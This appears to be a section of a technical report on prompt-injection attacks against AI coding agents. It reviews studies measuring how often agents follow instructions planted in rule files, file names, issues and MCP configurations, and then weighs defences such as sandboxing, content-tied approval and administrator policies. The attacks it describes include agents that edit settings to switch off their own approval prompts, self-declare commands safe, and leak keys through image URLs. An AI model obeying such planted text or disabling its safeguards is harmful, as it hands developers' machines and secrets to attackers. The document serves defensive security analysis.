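### Where 41% to 84% comes from

A different team, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), built AIShellJack, which operates real editors automatically, for *Your AI, My Shell*. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in VS Code 1.102 on a Linux virtual machine. For each test, the system opened a new copy of the editor and loaded a small public project with a rule file containing planted text. It then prompted the agent to refactor the project according to the rules, allowed it 180 seconds and logged every terminal command.

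The team wrote 314 pieces of planted text from a public library of security tests. They covered 70 attack techniques catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK, from listing environment variables to creating a user account. Most of the texts described the task in words and left the agent to work out the command.

Each text ran once in each of nine set-ups, for 2,826 tests in all. Five of the set-ups used Cursor's Auto mode, in which Cursor picks the model, on five different projects. Success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. The other four used Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in each editor, on the TypeScript project only. The results for that project were:

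| Editor and model | Attack succeeded | Agent ran no commands | Agent ran only harmless commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

The 41% is therefore for Copilot with Gemini on one project, and the 84% is for Cursor's Auto mode on whichever of five projects had the highest attack success rate. Some of the numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper's text gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but its table gives 73.9%, which is more consistent with the failures listed beside it. The outcomes for Cursor with Claude add up to nearly 104%. With 314 tests, the 41% rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points from chance alone. Each attack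 text was run only once, so the results don't show whether the same text would work again.

Software judged success by comparing the logged commands with the expected one. It needed to match only a fifth of the expected command's parts, which is a generous rule. But two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the software was right about successful attacks 99.1% of the time. They also found that 89.6% of successful attacks carried out everything the planted text described. If that share holds in every set-up, roughly 37% to 75% of attacks were completed.

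Both editors had auto-approval on, and VS Code's list of forbidden terminal commands was empty. In the earlier formula, *c* was 1 throughout, so the success rates estimate *p*, how often the model obeys. The client ran commands because its settings allowed it to, so none of the 2,826 results tests for a configuration-trust flaw.

The client still affected the rates. Attacks succeeded less often in Copilot than in Cursor, by 17 percentage points with Claude and 33 with Gemini. Neither client asked for approval, so the most likely explanation is that they gave the models different prompts and tools. Gemini was clearly more resistant than Claude in Copilot but not in Cursor, so it is hard to call either model safer in general.

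The wording of the planted text mattered most. In a smaller test with 20 attacks on Cursor's Auto mode, between 15 and 19 succeeded when the researchers varied the user's request, but between 0 and 19 succeeded when they varied how the planted text presented its task. The published rates therefore apply to one style of wording, which the researchers chose to be persuasive. A real attacker would also look for persuasive wording, so the versions that failed are little evidence that the editor is safe.

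### With approval prompts on

With default settings, such an attack usually succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the user approves the command. If the model tries to run the command in 41% of cases and the user approves one in ten of those attempts, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time. If the user approves every attempt, it succeeds 41% of the time. The AIShellJack tests involved no user, so they don't show which rate is closer to ordinary use.

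With default settings, some attacks would probably succeed even against attentive users, because VS Code now runs common read-only commands without approval and some attacks only gather information about the machine. These attacks were among the most successful in Cursor's Auto mode, succeeding 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for attacks that send data out. Default settings would probably block the more damaging commands more often than the harmless-looking ones, and a single overall success rate would hide that difference.

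In the *Cuckoo Attack* tests, eight pairs offered auto-approval. Seven of them needed between one and four approvals with it off and none with it on.

Auto-approval is common enough for the AIShellJack rates to matter. Liu and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 64 of them used the feature, which is a little over half whether the total was 124 or 112 (the paper gives both). Of those 64, 49 said they understood the risk, and 44 of those 49 would or might keep using auto-approval. The respondents were volunteers from developer and academic forums, so other developers may behave differently.

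Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that attacks don't need auto-approval, and they ran another 314 tests to support this. The planted text contained instructions to put the attacker's commands into the project's source code. In 277 tests (88.2%), the agent's code contained the malicious pattern. A developer who later runs the program also runs those commands, with no approval prompt from the client. This is good evidence that requiring approval for terminal commands is not enough protection. But the percentage again measures how often the model followed the planted instructions, and the harm comes when a developer runs the program.

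### How small weaknesses combined

For *Takedown*, Lee and colleagues examined the client software of eight agents, four of which were VS Code extensions. They intercepted messages between the agents and their models, used test prompts to trigger the agents' tools, and watched for changes in local configuration files and databases. They read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered much of the rest. They withheld the names and versions of all eight agents because the vendors were still dealing with the reports.

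The researchers counted an attack as successful only if, without user approval, it ran a command of the attacker's choice or leaked files from anywhere on the machine. With default settings, they ran such commands in five agents and leaked files through four. They don't say how many attempts this took, so the study has no success rate to compare with AIShellJack's.

Several of the complete attacks combined weaknesses that looked minor on their own. One was essentially the attack on Copilot's auto-approval setting, in which a permitted file edit removed the approval prompt for the next command.

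Another attack began with a library that a legitimate project had included from a different repository. The attacker put instructions in the name of one of the library's files. The client listed file names in every prompt, so the model received the instructions even if the user never opened the file. The client also let the model state whether a command needed approval, and the instructions were to state that it didn't. Obedience and the approval gate can't be treated separately here, because the gate depended on the model's own answer. In the formula, a model that obeyed the instructions would also set *c* to 1.

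The third attack leaked a key. The agent read instructions in a GitHub issue and opened a file outside the project, which its client allowed without approval. It then drew a diagram that included an image from the attacker's server, with the key in the image's address. The editor sent the key to that server when it tried to load the image. The leak required both reading the file and drawing the diagram.

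The smaller findings concern the gate and don't depend on a model's choices:

- One agent kept a list of allowed commands but checked only whether an allowed command appeared somewhere in the line, even in a comment.
- All but one of the agents with their own file tools mishandled symbolic links that led outside the project. Wiz published its GhostApproval attacks on the same weakness ten months later.
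- Of the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offer tools to an agent, seven let the agent use them without approval.

Such a fault is stronger evidence than an obedience rate because anyone with the same version of the client could reproduce it every time. The study reported 15 issues, two of which had received CVE numbers by the time of writing. Vendors had dismissed some further findings as intended behaviour.

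### Tests on newer products

All of these numbers describe products from mid-2025, and some will be more out of date than others. VS Code has since added approval prompts, so repeating the *Cuckoo Attack* tests there should require more approvals. The new approval prompts would barely affect the AIShellJack rates, because that test ran with approvals switched off, but new models and client prompts could raise or lower those rates.

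Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on current versions of Cursor and Copilot. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes the AIShellJack tests again, but those used 2025 versions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions success rates of up to 84% for attacks through rule files, templates and MCP servers. This seems to be the AIShellJack figure, which covers only rule files.

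*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on recent products. The test covered 12 agents, including Codex 0.120.0, Claude Code 2.1.88 and Cline 3.77.0, with models such as GPT-5.5. The researchers' tool, CORA, uses a language model to help find every source from which a client builds its prompt, runs the client to confirm those sources, and then tries attacks automatically. In a typical attack, text from a web page gets the agent to save it in a memory file or a skill. The client later loads that file with more authority than it gives a web page, or in every project.

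CORA found 282 vulnerable sources, and attacks worked against all 12 agents tested, which did not include Cursor or Copilot. Some attacks led to code execution. OpenAI and Google have since released versions of Codex and Gemini CLI that reduce the problem. An attack requires the model to save the text and the client to load it, so these results don't separate the model's obedience from the client's gate. Memory files are not governing files, so most of the 282 are probably not configuration-trust flaws.

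Other studies from 2026 compare clients or models but don't repeat the 2025 tests. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), all four attacks through a malicious MCP server succeeded in Cursor, which gave no warnings. Cline warned the user, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI stopped some attacks. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates Cursor's risk from poisoned tools as medium to high, partly because of MCPoison, which Cursor had fixed in July 2025.

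A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested only whether models would obey injected instructions. Participants attacked anonymised models in prepared scenarios, some involving coding, and a judge checked whether the model made the malicious tool call. By contrast, a project called GitInject reproduced eleven attacks on working build servers at GitHub, with agents from four AI providers.

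### AI agents that look for the flaws

In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one coding agent to find flaws in others. Their system maps how data and commands move through an agent's code. Claude Code then searches the code for ten types of weakness, and the system marks these and the agent's safeguards on the map. The system looks for paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, writes an attack for each path and delivers it to the running agent over several turns of conversation.

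The researchers tested five open-source products: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo Code. They confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering each one, and 12 have CVE numbers so far. Auditing an agent took about 40 minutes on average. The vulnerabilities include code injection and writing outside the permitted folder, but the researchers don't say how many of the 44 involve a client that trusted a governing file.

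The averages imply that reading the code turned up about 70 suspected paths, but only running the agents could show which 44 led to a confirmed attack. In the other 26, a safeguard may have blocked the attack, the path may have been unreachable, or the generated attack may not have been good enough. The method needs source code, which limits its use by outsiders testing closed products such as Cursor, though a vendor could use it on its own client before each release.

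## Which defences address which flaw

In an attack through a governing file, someone or something writes the file, the client reads it and acts on its contents, and a program then runs with the developer's rights. Six design measures each intervene at one of these stages, so a measure that would have stopped one attack may have no effect on another.

### Six measures

The strictest measure is to prevent all of the agent's tools from changing governing files. For example, Zed's *Sandboxing* describes how the editor lets a sandboxed command write to the project but not to the repository's `.git` folder, even if the user has approved writing anywhere else on the disk.

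A client can instead let the agent propose any edit but require the user's approval before saving changes to a governing file. An "Undo" button after saving is no substitute, because the client may already have acted on the new contents.

Both measures work only if the client correctly identifies the file it is about to change. To do this, it must resolve links, redundant dots and differences in capitalisation before showing a prompt. A single check can also go out of date, because an agent with write access to a folder can replace a file there with a link after the client has checked the path. On Linux, Zed's sandbox therefore opens the file and keeps the operating system's reference to it, which stays with the same file even if the path later leads elsewhere. Zed can't guarantee this for projects on a Windows drive, though it found no way to exploit the gap in its own tests.

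Reading safety settings only from the user or an administrator works at a later stage. The client ignores any line in the project that turns off approval prompts, no matter who wrote it. Another defence ties approval to content. When the client is about to start a program, it compares the entry with the version the user approved, and asks for approval if the two differ or if no approval exists.

Confinement through the operating system, the sandboxing described earlier, takes effect once a process is running, regardless of why the process started.

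### The measures against four flaws

In this table, "stops" means the measure would have been enough by itself in the client as it was at the time. "Safety settings" means approval rules, not the commands in MCP entries.

| Measure | Copilot's auto-approval | CurXecute | MCPoison | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing files outside the agent's reach | Stops | Stops | No effect | Depends on enforcement |
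| Safety settings only from user or administrator | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Asking before the write | Stops | Stops | No effect | Only if the client asks about every edit |
| Identifying the real file | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops |
| Approval tied to content | No effect | Stops | Stops | Covers MCP entries only |
| Confining terminal commands | Limits the damage | No effect | No effect | No effect |

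The attack that turned on Copilot's auto-approval needed one edit to the project's `settings.json`, so blocking that edit or asking the user first would have kept approval prompts on. A client that read the setting only from the user's own file would have ignored the project's line, provided the agent couldn't edit the user's file too. Checking which file the path really pointed to would not have helped, because the path was genuine and Copilot had no rule protecting it. Tying approval to content would not have applied, because clients do this for MCP entries and hooks but not for editor preferences. A sandbox around terminal commands would have restricted the command that followed but not the edit itself, because the editing tool runs outside the sandbox.

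In **CurXecute**, the agent added an MCP entry. Banning such writes, or prompting before them, would have kept the entry off the disk until the user agreed to it. Approval tied to content would also have worked, because a new entry has no earlier approval to match. Ignoring a project's safety settings would not have helped, because Abu's attack wrote to the user-level file and the entry changed no approval rule. Checking the path would not have helped either, because it was genuine. A terminal sandbox would not have contained the attacker's program, because Cursor itself started it as an MCP server.

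**MCPoison.** Only tying approval to the contents of the configuration entry would have stopped this attack. A colleague's commit, not the agent, changed the command in the entry, so banning the agent's edits or prompting before them would have made no difference. Git wrote the new version to disk under the file's proper name, so a check on the real file would have found nothing wrong. The entry contained no approval rule, so restricting such rules would not have helped. A terminal sandbox would not have contained the command either, because Cursor started it outside one.

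**Capital letters.** Cursor already required approval before changing its MCP file, but its check missed the file when the path used different capital letters. Identifying the real file fixes this. A prompt before every edit, rather than only for listed files, would also have shown the user the oddly spelled path. A ban on editing the file would hold if the operating system enforced it on the file itself, but not if it only compared names as text. Since version 1.3, Cursor had required new approval for changed MCP entries, but the same trick could also change the task file, and Cursor could run tasks without approval. The attack didn't depend on a project's approval rules, and a terminal sandbox wouldn't have stopped it, because the editing tool and the client's own start-up of programs both run outside the sandbox.

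No single measure covers all four flaws. Only tying approval to content fully stops MCPoison, and only identifying the real file reliably stops the capital-letter bypass. A client needs both, plus one of the three measures that stop the Copilot attack. Two measures would be enough if the operating system blocked every write by the agent to a governing file and content-tied approval dealt with changes from elsewhere. But the client would then have to confine its editing tool, which the sandboxes in Cursor, VS Code and Zed don't cover.

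### Shared weaknesses

A ban on edits and a prompt before them can both depend on the same comparison of file names, and if that comparison is wrong, both fail. Both can also miss changes made by terminal commands. VS Code's security guide warns that approval for sensitive edits doesn't guard against such changes, and the *Cuckoo Attack* study found that route open in every pair it tested.

A terminal sandbox can block that route. Cursor says its sandbox protects `.vscode`, the repository's Git settings and hooks, and sensitive Cursor configuration. The editing tool still needs its own protection, as it does in VS Code.

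Prompts also share a weakness in that one setting can turn off several of them. In Copilot sessions, "Allow all" and global auto-approval skip the prompts for both sensitive edits and terminal commands, according to VS Code. An attacker who switched on global auto-approval would therefore also remove the prompt that protects other settings files from later edits. Approval fatigue weakens both content-tied approval and prompts before writes.

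Confinement doesn't depend on the user's attention, and VS Code's sandbox stays in force under "Allow all". But according to VS Code, Copilot may approve a sandboxed command before checking the user's rules, so a command the user has marked as needing approval can run without a prompt, with only the sandbox to limit it.

The sandbox also covers only some processes. Zed gives the example of an agent that edits a build script inside the sandbox and a developer who later runs it in an ordinary terminal. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported July 2026 research in which confinement was incomplete where trusted programs outside it later read the agent's files. Zed's Linux sandbox also determines what to protect only when it starts, so an agent can create Git's settings folder in a directory that had none, much as Cursor's agent could once create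 a dotfile that it wasn't allowed to edit.

### What three editors do by default

The documentation for late 2026 describes quite different defaults in Cursor, VS Code with Copilot, and Zed:

| Agent's action | Cursor | VS Code with Copilot | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an ordinary project file | Saves without asking | May save without asking | Asks |
| Edits a configuration file | Asks first | Documentation conflicts | Asks |
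| Runs a terminal command | Depends on the run mode | Asks, except for commands approved by rule or by Copilot itself | Asks |

Cursor's *Agent Security* describes approval as the default for terminal commands, but according to Cursor's guide to run modes, Auto-review has been the recommended default since version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026. In that mode, Cursor immediately runs calls on the user's allowlist and runs other shell commands in the sandbox if they can work there. A small classifier model on Cursor's servers reviews the remaining calls. Auto-review users will therefore see far fewer prompts than *Agent Security* suggests.

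Cursor's sandbox blocks most network addresses, but by default it allows GitHub, package registries and some general cloud services. The block should stop a command from contacting an attacker's own server, but it may not stop a leak through the attacker's account on an allowed service.

Cursor also departs from the rule that safety settings should come only from the user or an administrator. A project's `sandbox.json`, which takes priority over the user's copy, can add network addresses and writable folders. In version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, and later, users can make the agent ask before reading files outside the project, but a value in the project's file overrides that choice too. A person working alone has no team policy to limit these changes.

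In VS Code, the user sets the approval rules for terminal commands and web addresses. Microsoft's documentation does not state that this also applies to global auto-approval, the setting that caused the problem in 2025. The sandbox is off by default, according to the VS Code settings reference. A user who turns it on has to restrict the network separately, because the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing connections by default.

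It is unclear which files the prompt before sensitive edits covers by default. The release notes for Visual Studio Code 1.104 describe it as on by default for dotfiles and some other files. However, the settings reference from August 2026 shows an empty default list of patterns, and a later guide advises users to configure the protection when they need it. VS Code may have built-in patterns that the reference doesn't show. A developer who relies on this prompt should set the patterns explicitly and test them.

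VS Code also appears to have narrowed its use of content-tied approval. In July 2025 it introduced a prompt for MCP servers whose configuration had changed. According to its current description, servers in a project's own configuration inherit workspace trust, while VS Code can prompt again when servers from other sources change. The settings reference adds that VS Code automatically starts new and changed servers by default. If so, a colleague could change a command in a trusted project and the developer might see no new prompt, which is the problem Cursor fixed in MCPoison. Microsoft advises developers to review such changes themselves.

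By default, Zed asks the user before most actions. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, even if the user allows everything, Zed still prompts or refuses when the agent touches its settings folders. Users' file-name patterns ignore capitalisation by default, so a rule for `.cursor` would also match `.Cursor`.

Zed's sandbox covers terminal commands and web requests by its own agent. Zed acknowledges that it does not cover the agent's editing tool, MCP servers or agents from other companies. On Linux, if the required sandboxing program is missing, Zed may run the command outside the sandbox and show a warning in the output, which the developer may not read until the command has finished.

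### What only administrators can enforce

A user, or an agent that gains control of the user's settings, can turn off almost any of these defaults, but neither can override an administrator's policy. VS Code has supplied policy templates for Windows since version 1.69, and its guide explains how organisations distribute policies through device-management software.

Administrators can now also forbid automatic approval in VS Code and Copilot's command-line agent through a file in a private company repository, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). Copilot applies the rule to everyone with a licence under the company's account. Anyone who can change that repository can change the rule for all of them, so the repository needs tighter access controls than an ordinary code repository.

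According to GitHub (2026), VS Code's June 2026 releases added support for managed settings in a local JSON file, for machines that aren't under device management. Such a file can restrain an agent only if the developer's ordinary account can't write to it. Otherwise the agent could edit the policy, as it could other files that govern its behaviour.

Managed settings can also require the sandbox and disable the switch that turns it off. However, Copilot may still run some calls to a tool without asking a person, even when a policy excludes that tool from automatic approval. The Claude and Codex agents in VS Code can't enforce Copilot's managed controls. VS Code disables both agents where those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception, in which case they run without the same restrictions.

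Administrators can limit Cursor's available run modes, set network rules for the sandbox and, on Enterprise plans, require approval for reads outside the project. If a team defines its own instructions for Auto-review, Cursor ignores those in users' and projects' files. This protects companies from safety settings supplied by a project, but individual users lack that protection.

### What the measures cost

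If clients ignored all project settings that affect safety, teams could no longer share those settings. Each new developer would have to set up the same MCP servers and network exceptions by hand, and some would copy them from a chat message with less scrutiny than a commit gets. Cursor recommends committing `sandbox.json` when a project needs common rules.

A client could reduce this drawback by accepting project settings that tighten its rules and ignoring those that loosen them. Cursor's Auto-review does not make this distinction. Its instructions are plain sentences that make the classifier more inclined to allow or block an action, and Cursor merges both kinds from the project with the user's own. MCP entries can't be sorted this way, because their purpose is to start a program. For shared entries, the client can show the command and tie approval to it, which requires one prompt per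 change and keeps the file in the repository.

Developers also have good reasons to let agents edit configuration. Cursor's guide suggests asking the agent to require approval for every command that controls Amazon's cloud service, which the agent does by editing `permissions.json`. A ban on such edits would block even requests that make the client safer. A prompt before the write lets the developer delegate the work and still reject a line they didn't ask for. The prompt has to show the proposed text, because the agent may edit the same file whether it is following a developer's request to tighten the rules or a planted instruction to loosen them.

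Confinement makes some ordinary work harder. On macOS, programs that connect through SSH may fail in Zed's sandbox even after the user has approved the address, and on Windows the sandbox requires the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Commands that need wider access must run outside the sandbox, where the only remaining check is a prompt or a classifier. However, confinement is the only one of the six measures that can reduce the number of prompts, because developers are asked about fewer routine commands.
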